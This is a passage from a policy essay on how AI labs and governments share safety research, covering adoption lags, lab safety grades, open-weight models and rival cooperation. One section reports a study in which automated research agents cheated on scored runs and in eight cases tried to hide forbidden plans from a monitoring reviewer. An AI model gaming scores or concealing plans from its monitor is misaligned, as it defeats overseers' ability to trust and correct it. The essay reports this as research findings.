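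Redaction withholds the most dangerous or commercially valuable details, but it makes a result harder to reproduce, so readers may have to trust the lab's claim that the fix works. Sandhaus and colleagues recommend a similar approach for self-driving cars, with tiers that separate safety-essential knowledge from details of a company's design. Someone still has to decide which knowledge is safety-essential, and official rules can define it too narrowly. The crash data that companies must report is often little more than the month, the manufacturer and whether anyone was hurt.

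Labs could share a complete fix privately, without publishing instructions for an attack, either directly or through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum. A variant called federated learning, which one of the car companies was developing, lets organisations improve a common model on their own data without showing that data to each other. AI labs might be able to train a shared jailbreak detector this way. However, private sharing leaves out everyone who isn't invited, and outsiders can't check whether members are holding back their best work.

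The LessWrong post suggests that auditors could read a lab's unpublished safety research under a confidentiality agreement and certify that the lab shares enough. Audits wouldn't spread safety methods by themselves, but they could help distinguish labs that withhold research from those that are too busy to publish it. The post expresses more doubt about a law requiring publication, because labs might relabel safety research as capability research or do less of it. Tax breaks for labs that publish would avoid those incentives, but labs might then relabel capability research as safety research.

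### Private capabilities and public alignment

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, another LessWrong essay, proposes that states publish their alignment methods, including code, training procedures and evaluations, but keep secret the work that makes systems more powerful. In its example, the United States develops a better way to detect deceptive answers. Publishing the method would make its adversaries less likely to lose control of their AI while preserving the US lead in capabilities, whereas classifying it would leave them with more dangerous systems.

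This is a strong argument for sharing monitoring tools and interpretability research, which mostly add little to capabilities. But the essay goes too far in claiming that sharing alignment methods gives up no strategic advantage. An army can't make much use of a system it can't trust, so a method that makes AI controllable also lets a rival use more of it. The essay concedes that reinforcement learning from human feedback improves both alignment and capability. For such mixed methods, it recommends redacting the details that matter for capabilities and accepting a small loss where that isn't possible.

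The proposal also aims to prevent AI-enabled dictatorship, but it may undermine that aim. As the essay points out, dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who have families and moral limits. Autonomous systems could remove that check. A dictator would need those systems to obey reliably, and some published alignment methods would help with that. The proposal also calls for publishing the results of attacks on models, along with tests that anyone can run. Without exceptions, that would expose working jailbreaks and let developers train on the test questions.

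Classified research is a harder problem. Researchers in a secret government programme can read every published safety paper and contribute nothing in return. Outsiders can't see what they have discovered or whether the programme uses known safeguards. The researchers may even be unable to warn colleagues elsewhere about a flaw that affects them all. The incentives that lead some companies to publish, such as attracting researchers who want credit for their work, are much weaker in a programme whose existence may be secret.

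The essay accepts that state agencies won't publish voluntarily and proposes that legislatures require it. An independent technical authority would decide what counts as alignment research, and international inspectors would check compliance, as they do for nuclear material. Inspectors with security clearance could at least confirm that a programme uses known safeguards without revealing anything about its capabilities. Getting its discoveries published would be harder, because the officials who know enough to judge whether a method is safe to release would often work for the agency that wants to keep it secret.

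## Unequal capacity to use shared research, and adoption that comes too late

Not every lab can use a published method. A lab's absorptive capacity is its ability to understand, reproduce and apply research done elsewhere. A lab that lacks this capacity gains little from the safety commons, however openly its rivals share their work. Even a capable lab may adopt a method too late for the systems it was needed for.

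### Learning from rivals takes research

The standard economic treatment comes from Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*. They assume that companies do research partly to invent things and partly to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. In simplified form, their formula is

usable knowledge = own research + c × (spillovers from rivals + public research)

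The factor c is the company's absorptive capacity. It lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the company's own research.

Suppose rivals and public bodies have published 100 units of safety research, and c is the share of it that a lab can use. A lab with c = 0.8 can use 80 units, and a lab with c = 0.1 can use 10. One simple rule that gives both values is c = g/(g + 10), where g is the number of units of research the lab does itself. Under this rule, a lab that does no research can't use any of the 100 units. A lab that does 40 units has 120 to work with, including its own, while a lab that does just over one unit has about 11.

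This weakens the incentive to free-ride. In the two-lab model with full spillover, lab B spent nothing because A's 100 units were more than the 36 it wanted. If both labs' absorptive capacity follows the rule above, B spends about 28 and A about 82, so total research rises from 100 to 110. The labs' joint payoff still falls slightly, from 220 to about 210, because B now has to pay to learn what it used to copy for free.

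Spillovers still reduce research in this example, since the labs would spend 136 if neither could learn from the other. But Cohen and Levinthal showed that spillovers can also raise an industry's total research spending, because a company with more to learn from its rivals has more reason to do the research that lets it learn.

Leahy and Neary (2007) used the idea that learning from others' research is costly to re-examine the view that research joint ventures are always desirable when members share all their information. A lab that can apply only a tenth of a joint programme's results has little reason to pay for it, even if it receives all the papers and code.

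The formula doesn't specify which kind of research raises c, and this matters for AI labs. Inoculation prompting is a small change to ordinary fine-tuning, so engineers who have only worked on making models more capable could probably apply it. Their lab could have a high c without a safety team, and so could easily free-ride. Interpretability takes more specialised skills, so a lab that neglects it will find other labs' results harder to use. Absorptive capacity therefore discourages free-riding least among labs that are strong in everything except safety.

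### What a lab needs before it can use a method

| Need | Purpose | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | Choosing settings and noticing when a method has gone wrong | The lab applies the method badly and doesn't realise |
| Computing power | Retraining the model and comparing versions | The lab tries one version, or tests only small models |
| Access to model internals | Changing the model's weights or reading its internal activity | The lab can use only prompts and outside filters |
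| Test infrastructure | Measuring what the method fixed and what it damaged | The lab can't tell a repair from a failure |

A firm that rents a model from another company usually lacks the third, even if its staff are very good. A developer with all four still has to refit many methods to each new model.

One reason is that the training data often comes from the model itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 1,601 methods that AI agents proposed for making models safer, and 74% of them drew on answers from the model that needed fixing. For example, to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), a developer can collect the model's own honest answers and train it to give the same answers when a user pushes back, but each model needs a new set of answers.

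Training a model on answers from another source can damage it. A research proposal that Chen and colleagues reprint cites an experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Training the model on its own current answers raised its score for resisting sycophancy from 48.9 to about 62 and hardly changed its general knowledge, while training it on outdated answers from another source damaged its capabilities. The proposal also warns that some faster training software drops a feature specific to this model family, which corrupts the training. A team used to another family could easily miss this.

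The tests also need refitting, because those that used to be informative become too easy as models become more capable. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on it, since a model above that range has too little room to improve and one below it may be unable to do the task.

Adapting a method is still much less work than inventing one. When Chen and colleagues retrained models up to 4.7 times larger with the same recipes, the gains persisted.

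### Automated alignment researchers

AI agents may soon do much of the refitting. A study by Chen and colleagues, which came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme in August 2026, tested whether agents could do this kind of safety research from start to finish on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open-weight model.

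Four other agents first surveyed the literature. Each research agent then read the survey and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote the code. A monitor, also running on Claude, rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

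Each method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, so raising a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half the gap. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method for every failure also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, which Anthropic's summary highlights, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method for deception did only 20% better than the best human one. The humans also couldn't revise their ideas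 after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest.

The methods probably also made the models worse at following detailed instructions. Scores on this ability fell in all ten repaired models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study's capability check did not flag these drops because it had too few test questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A company with paying customers would want a stricter check.

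### Who gains from automated researchers?

The low price of agents should help small labs. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, plus 75 hours on one chip for 150 half-hour training runs. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own, so a lab with few experienced researchers may not be at much of a disadvantage.

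Anthropic has also released the software that runs the agents, so anyone can use it. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already released a similar agent in March, which reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks. Outsiders could even do the refitting for a lab that doesn't do it itself. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had 12 agents work for a week on each of two larger Chinese open-weight models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, and the agents reduced all ten failures together. But the repaired versions would protect only the people who chose to run them.

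Frontier labs also keep the advantage of using their best agents before anyone else and applying them to models that outsiders can't reach. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of the somewhat stronger Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve the score on that same audit, so the two versions may differ more in real use.

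Other labs have to rent agents of this quality, and they can lose access suddenly. The Future of Life Institute reports that within days of Claude Fable 5's release in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model under export-control rules.

The agents also need someone to watch them. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of it was harmless, such as rerunning the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The researchers caught these partly by reading the agents' written reasoning, and an agent better at deception might not leave such evidence.

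Automated researchers will probably narrow the gap between labs for failures that public benchmarks already measure. They may widen it for failures that appear only in the most capable systems, because only a few labs have those systems and there may be no test for measuring improvement. Some of these failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment on them would take far longer than half an hour.

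In the study's runs on sycophancy, removing the literature survey cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, and preventing the agents from reading one another's results cut it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each condition had only one run, so these differences could be partly due to chance. If they hold up, a lab that withholds its findings will slow down other labs' automated researchers as well as their human ones.

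### From a finding to a rival's product

The adoption lag is the time between a safety finding and its working use in another developer's system. The table gives three illustrative versions. In the second, automated researchers speed up reproduction and refitting. In the third, the finder also publishes a short note immediately, and the adopting lab hurries its release.

| Step | Ordinary pace | With automated researchers | Everybody hurries |
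|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 1 week |
| Reproduction | 4 weeks | 1 week | 1 week |
| Refitting | 6 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Testing and deployment | 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |
| **Adoption lag** | **24 weeks** | **17 weeks** | **8 weeks** |
| Danger removed over an 18-month endgame | 35% | 39% | 45% |

The last row repeats the earlier calculation in which a method halves the danger wherever a developer uses it, so immediate adoption would remove 50% of the danger. Automating the research saves seven weeks here. Writing up a finding quickly and giving the fix priority in the release schedule together save another nine weeks, and neither requires scientific talent.

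Capabilities move quickly by comparison. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of model capability. Between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026, 17 models held the top place, for a median of about seven weeks each. At the ordinary pace in the table, the lead would change hands about three times before a rival deployed the method. Even at the hurried pace, deployment would take slightly longer than a typical lead lasts. A six-month embargo would extend the ordinary lag to 50 weeks, about as long as GPT-4 stayed on top, by far the longest lead in Epoch's data.

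The seven-week figure overstates how often the leading lab changes. Epoch counts models, so a lab that overtakes its own model starts a new lead. Some leads also ended on differences smaller than the margin of error. But a safety method often has to be refitted to a new model, whoever built it. A developer can reduce the extra work by adding the method to training that its next model needs anyway, but this leaves the current model unprotected until the next one is ready.

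### Work that can only be done late

Some research can't be done until the systems it concerns are built or nearly built. Byrnes (2023), in *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, uses "endgame safety" for the safety work that people couldn't do, or didn't do, until powerful and potentially uncontrollable artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) was almost ready or already running. For example, nobody can check what an error in a particular line of code would do before that code is written.

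Byrnes accepts that this work is important and unavoidable, but he rejects two conclusions drawn from it. One is that developers should reach the endgame sooner so that the important research can begin. He compares this to having every safety researcher hibernate for some years, and argues that they should do what they can in those years and then do the late work as well. After a reader objected that hardly anyone argues for an earlier endgame so crudely, Byrnes added a more sensible version, in which an earlier endgame would unfold more slowly because developers would have less spare computing power to exploit. He doubts that too, since he thinks there is already enough computing power for a fast endgame.

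Another reader's argument for haste has held up fairly well. If AI systems will do most safety research, the share of their effort that goes to safety at that point matters most. With three leading labs, one of them focused on safety, the share might be a third. If the field waited two years and five less careful labs caught up, it might be an eighth. The reader acknowledged that this depends on several assumptions, including that the systems can do useful safety research and are safe enough to trust. The automated researchers of 2026 support the first assumption for failures that are easy to measure. But the argument leaves out what human researchers would have found in those two years, and a lab's share of automated research depends on its budget and choices as well as on how many rivals it has.

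Byrnes also rejects the conclusion that money should move from today's research to the endgame. Researchers will know more by then, but they will also be in a hurry, because if they delay, someone less careful may deploy first. Hiring a hundred times as many people won't make the work go a hundred times as fast. New concepts can take years to clarify and more years to win acceptance, and complex tools take time to build and debug. Researchers might also reproduce a dangerous failure and still not know how to fix it, or apply a patch that only hides it. They might find that the whole design is wrong when there is no time left to start again.

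Automated researchers weaken the point about hiring, since a lab can start a thousand agents in an afternoon, but they strengthen the case for early work in another way. Chen and colleagues' agents made progress in hours because people had already spent years defining the failures, building benchmarks and publishing methods. Without a benchmark for a failure, the agents would have had no score to improve. Tests and basic concepts are therefore good candidates for funding now, while fitting a method to a particular model can wait until that model exists.

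### How far safety practice differs between companies

Published ratings roughly show how unevenly companies have adopted known precautions. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence for 37 indicators, then averaged the grades. The top mark is 4.3. The first column comes from the previous edition of the index.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July grade |
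|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F |

Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved. The gap between the best and worst of the eight grew from 1.69 points to 2.19. Part of that increase may be due to the indicators on serious incidents and military use that were added in the July edition.

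The details suggest that lack of capacity isn't the main reason for the low grades. A safety framework is a company's document saying which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The leading companies publish theirs, so anyone can copy the good parts without a large computing budget. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek still have not published one. xAI has, but no procedure links a breach of its danger thresholds to the decision to release a model. Meta published a more detailed framework and rose from sixth place to fourth in about seven months.

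The grades partly measure openness, so a company that quietly adopts a rival's precautions would get little credit for them. Copying the leaders would also bring limited gains in safety, because no company scored above D+ for preparing for catastrophic risks, and the institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their systems came close to certain dangers.

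Government tests of open-weight models compare capability more directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well GLM-5.2, a Z.ai model from June 2026, could carry out cyberattacks. It performed about as well as a Claude model from February on narrow tasks, and about as well as one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. That put it four to seven months behind the frontier, while earlier open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks at its release, but well below the strongest closed American models.

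Safeguards on open-weight models haven't kept up with the models' capabilities. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that people can easily get around these models' protections because nobody controls access to them. This also limits which parts of the safety commons their developers can use. A filter outside the model works only if the person running the model leaves it on, so developers who release weights need protections inside the model that survive further training. Much of what closed labs learn from monitoring their own customers won't help them. Official reviews may also miss open-weight models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a voluntary White House scheme for examining cyber risks reportedly covered only closed models.

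### Are the weaker labs too far behind to matter?

If the labs that adopt safety research slowly also build much weaker systems, their slowness might do little harm. By the time their models became dangerous, the methods would be old and well tested, and the leading labs would have better defences.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged behind the world's best models by an average of four months. For each day from January to late May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model hadn't been significantly better. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must score strictly higher than the older leader.

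Epoch AI warns that its method may understate the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers couldn't prepare for, and closed labs don't always release their best systems. Other comparisons give somewhat longer delays. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and an October 2026 entry in its *Data Insights* puts open-weight models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

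A follower four to seven months behind the leading lab may have little or no time to adopt a safeguard before it needs one. Suppose the leading lab reaches a dangerous capability and finds a good safeguard on the same day, and a follower adopts the safeguard at the ordinary pace, after 24 weeks. If the follower is four months behind in capability, it has the dangerous capability for nearly seven weeks without the safeguard. If it is seven months behind, it can have the safeguard in place about six weeks before reaching the capability, if it chooses to adopt it. With a six-month embargo, the safeguard would come too late in both cases.

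The objection is stronger if only the most capable system could cause an irreversible catastrophe, because a follower would then matter mainly if it took the lead. The objection is much weaker for dangers that begin at a fixed level of ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because a model that reaches that level is no less dangerous if another model reached it first. Where one failure could harm everyone, as under the weakest-link rule, a few months' delay gives the leaders some time to prepare but doesn't remove the risk.

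A lab with a poor safety grade doesn't always lag far behind the leaders. Meta's overall safety grade was only a D+, but Muse Spark, its closed model from April 2026, scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6 from two months earlier. The lag between the leaders and open-weight models limits what careful labs can do on their own. If the leaders stopped for four months to test their systems while the makers of open-weight models continued at their usual pace, the two groups would be about level when the testing ended.

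## Why states contribute unevenly, and what rivals can share

Governments also worry that followers will catch up while careful developers stop to test. But their reasons to pay for safety research differ from a lab's, because a government has to deal with a failure's harm to its whole population. How much a government will pay depends on whether it hosts frontier labs, how badly a failure abroad could hurt it, what it can afford, and whether the results would help a rival.

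Suppose a research programme costs 10 and would reduce the expected damage from AI worldwide by 100. A state that would suffer 20% of this damage gains 20, so it should be willing to pay for the programme alone. But if the results would also strengthen a rival, and the state counts that as a loss of 12, its gain falls to 8 and it won't pay. A state that would suffer 3% of the damage gains only 3, so it won't pay alone either, but four such states would gain 12 between them and could share the cost.

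Hosting AI labs can make a government more or less willing to pay for safety research. The research protects people only if developers use it, and a host government can order its labs to do so, while other governments have to persuade foreign companies. But the host also gets tax revenue and military advantages from its labs, so it has more to lose if precautions slow them down.

### Who has reason to pay

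The United States has the strongest reasons to contribute. It hosts most of the leading labs and can afford almost any research programme, and a serious failure could easily happen there first. But President Donald Trump doesn't want the country to share its technological lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The government could still fund safety research, but it has a reason to keep the results secret, and secret results would add nothing to the safety commons. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance warned against "excessive regulation", as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reports. A government with that view might prefer research to rules, since publishing a method doesn't oblige anyone to use it.

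Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is behind the United States but close enough to believe it can catch up. A follower can learn from the leader's published safety research, and it has less reason to hide its own because it has less of a lead to protect. But precautions that slow its labs would make it harder to catch up. American AI failures could also harm China. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the two governments would probably want to warn each other if an autonomous AI agent broke into websites in either country.

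Britain is home to Google DeepMind, which has an American owner. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that Britain and Canada lack the scale to keep pace with the United States and China, and should concentrate on putting AI to use safely. Britain also tests foreign companies' models through its AI Security Institute. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and planned to put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). If Britain funds safety work partly to gain influence, it may prefer work that other governments notice, such as testing new models, over slow alignment research.

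The European Union's power over AI companies comes mainly from its market. It can require anyone who sells there to take precautions, and the companies then bear most of the cost. This arrangement makes research spending seem less urgent. The benefits of the research are also spread over 27 member states, each of which might prefer the others to pay. A common budget reduces this problem inside the EU but doesn't make non-members contribute.

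Middle powers such as Canada, Japan, South Korea and Brazil have money and skilled people, but Brookings argues that none of them can match the United States and China across the whole range of AI technology. Many depend on foreign systems that they can't control, so they are highly exposed to other countries' failures. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, an essay from the NUS Asia Research Institute, concludes that building international safety frameworks now falls to the middle powers because the United States and China have put their own interests first. This may be a good argument about who ought to act, but it doesn't give any single middle power enough reason to pay.

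### What rivals could share without helping each other too much

Fear of helping a rival should matter less in some areas of research than in others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) tries to identify where it matters least.

Rivals have helped each other with dangerous technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. Researchers in rival countries also work together for reasons that have little to do with their governments. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors.

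Bucknall and colleagues check four areas of joint work for four risks. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, or it could help the rival more than it helps the country sharing its knowledge. It could reveal other secrets, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure. It could give a partner a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

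| Area | More capable AI everywhere | A relative gain for the rival | Exposed secrets | Chances to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification mechanisms** | Unlikely, unless the method reveals unknown properties of a model | Low if both sides already know the claim they are checking | Possible if inspectors visit data centres or partners discuss chip designs | A hidden backdoor could let a country fake compliance |
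| **Protocols** | Very unlikely | Very low | Low if the partners avoid national security topics | No access to AI systems, but countries can bend standards to suit themselves |
| **Infrastructure** | Possible, because tools and chips have many uses | Possible, but partners can more easily notice a rival's progress | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of chips, or backdoors |
| **Evaluations** | Little direct effect | Possible if partners share ways to get the best performance from a model | High for cyberattacks, low for biased answers | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing |

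A verification mechanism is a technical way to check a claim, for example that a developer used no more than an agreed amount of computing power to train a model. It suits cooperation between rivals because it can confirm the claim without revealing anything else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly unarmed observation aircraft overhead, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Partners could reduce the risk of a backdoor in the software by publishing it and paying people to find flaws. The technology isn't ready, though, because methods of checking computing power are at an early stage and the mechanisms would also have to withstand physical tampering.

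Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a rule about when a developer should stop. They mostly record what both sides already know, so writing them together reveals few secrets. The main danger is political. Bucknall and colleagues describe a case, which they consider exceptional, in which Chinese companies promoted telecommunications standards that suited them, giving China a reason to impose those standards on foreign companies.

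Sharing evaluations could help a rival improve its own models, because getting a model to do its best in a test can take skill, and the rival could use the same techniques. Telling a language model to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved its results on many tasks. Rivals could still work together on tests for false or biased answers.

Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of cooperation in each area but say they did not study how useful it would be. None of them lists a Chinese employer, and a Chinese team might have judged the risks differently. The safest areas include little of the research that labs neglect. Two rivals could agree on every protocol and still have no good way to stop a model from deceiving its overseers. Verification could be more valuable, because it might let rivals trust each other enough to make larger agreements.

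### Paying a laggard with knowledge

Under a more ambitious agreement, a leading state would share some of its AI knowledge with a laggard, which would stay out of the race in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models this exchange. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building weapons.

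The two states are competing to make a breakthrough that would transform their strategic position. The leader starts with G more units of AI knowledge than the laggard. Each period of the game then has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research has a probability ν of making a discovery and a separate probability φ of causing a failure. Each failure costs both states λ, whoever caused it.
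3. If a discovery takes the more advanced state further, there is a probability θ that it is the breakthrough, and the race ends.
4. If the race goes on, the state with more knowledge decides how much to share.

A unit of knowledge is worth α in every period. If both states have the unit, they split this value equally; otherwise, the leader keeps all of it. After the breakthrough, the winner gains τ in each period and the other state loses κ.

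Under the agreement, each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one unit of older knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard does no research. If either state breaks the agreement, both go back to acting as they would without one, which usually means racing.

Suppose that α is 0.9, the leader has 12 units of knowledge and the laggard has 10. If the leader discovers a thirteenth unit and shares an older one, its knowledge is worth 6.75 per period, and the laggard's rises from 4.5 to 4.95. The leader would get 7.2 if it shared nothing. It gives up 0.45 per period to be certain of making the breakthrough first, and it no longer suffers from the laggard's failures. The laggard saves the cost of research and avoids repeating the leader's mistakes.

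Whether both states want this agreement depends on the size of the lead. In one case that Stafford and Trager calculate, α is 0.9, winning brings 1 per period and losing costs 4. The agreement works only when the laggard is exactly two units behind. If the gap is one unit, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race. If the gap is three or more, the leader has so little to fear that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect", since the gap can be too small or too large.

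In other cases, a large gap between the leader and the laggard is enough to prevent a race. If each discovery is worth little, a distant laggard gives up even if the leader shares nothing. A leader may also keep sharing with a distant laggard if the laggard's failures would hurt the leader badly. But if discoveries are worth too much, no gap is large enough to prevent a race.

Higher stakes can also make agreement easier. If the penalty for losing is 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept the agreement at any gap, but the leader would no longer offer it, because it has less to fear from a race.

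Stafford and Trager also test what happens when one side can't see what the other is doing. If the laggard can do research in secret, the agreement still works when the breakthrough is probably far off or failures are likely or damaging, because secret research then isn't worthwhile. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can instead share one unit on a fixed schedule. This also works for some parameter values, but a long run of bad luck could leave the leader with nothing new to share, and the laggard couldn't tell this from cheating. Each version hides only one state's actions, so the results don't show that an agreement would work between two states that both keep secrets.

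Money can be a worse form of payment than knowledge. A leader that pays the laggard to stay out keeps pulling ahead, and eventually it has no reason to go on paying. The laggard can see this coming, so it may refuse the payments and race from the beginning. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. (For some values in the model, however, money works and knowledge doesn't.)

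The draft's real-world example is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to the first version, which asked them to forgo them and offered little in return. The final treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Some people dispute that the treaty was such a trade, and some studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons.

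The model may not apply well to safety research. Its units represent knowledge in one area of AI, which can include how to operate a system safely, but Stafford and Trager don't model spending on safety. Safety findings alone would give a rival little reason to accept an agreement, because many of them are already public. China can use inoculation prompting, for example, without conceding anything. To make safety research worth bargaining for, the United States would have to withhold it from countries that refused the agreement, which would make those countries' systems more dangerous. A government that won't share its lead is also unlikely to offer more valuable knowledge. China may also refuse an agreement if it thinks it can soon catch up.

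### What states have built together

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which governments declare a common aim and pursue it separately, from collaboration, in which they work together. Most of what governments have signed so far is coordination, which costs very little.

The *International AI Safety Report* is a joint effort, but it doesn't need many funders. Britain's science ministry led work on the interim edition of May 2024, which involved 30 countries, including the United States and China, as well as the EU and the United Nations. One willing government can provide such a report for everyone, much as one country's vaccine research can benefit everyone. The report surveys existing research but doesn't fund new work. *The Singapore Consensus* sets priorities for new research but doesn't commit anyone to pay for it.

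The international network of AI safety institutes consists of government bodies that test AI models and study their risks. It grew partly out of agreements between pairs of countries, such as the one in the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*. China was not a founding member. In a pilot test, the network used Inspect, a testing tool from the British institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore. Neither came out of international cooperation, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Members mostly contribute what their own governments have already paid for, so countries with large institutes probably do most of the work. Britain also leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for safety research.

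During Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced their own dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

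InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House announcement gave no starting date for the US-China incident channel, and that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each country would tell the other. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. The experts who spoke to VOA did not expect technological cooperation.

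In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Discussing when to test and who should approve the results would be fairly safe, like other work on protocols. Discussing how to test a model's hacking skills would be much riskier for both countries. Neither exchange would cost much, and other countries would benefit only if the two governments passed on what they learned.

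Companies as well as states signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, dated November 9, 2026. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands joined the heads of ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). The companies promised to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, BetaKit reports. Test results that aren't sensitive would go into a public directory, a useful addition to the safety commons. But the French presidency's statement contained no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews.

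The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit reported on the call. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral were among the ten signatories. Mistral had the lowest grade of the nine, so keeping its promise could make the most difference.

Signatures are a poor guide to who contributes. Burnham took part in the November meeting, but Britain wasn't one of the six signatory states. Britain also didn't sign an earlier Paris statement in February 2025, which it said did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security", according to The Standard. Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025) lists China and the EU among that statement's signatories. Yet Britain led the international safety report and built one of the main testing tools, and both are worth more to other countries than a signature.

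### Should the middle powers pool their money?

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes an October 2026 proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr for cooperation among middle powers, including India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members. These countries would pool resources for safety research institutions, share test facilities and set up common systems for reporting incidents. They would also open their combined markets only to companies that accept pre-deployment safety tests and independent audits.

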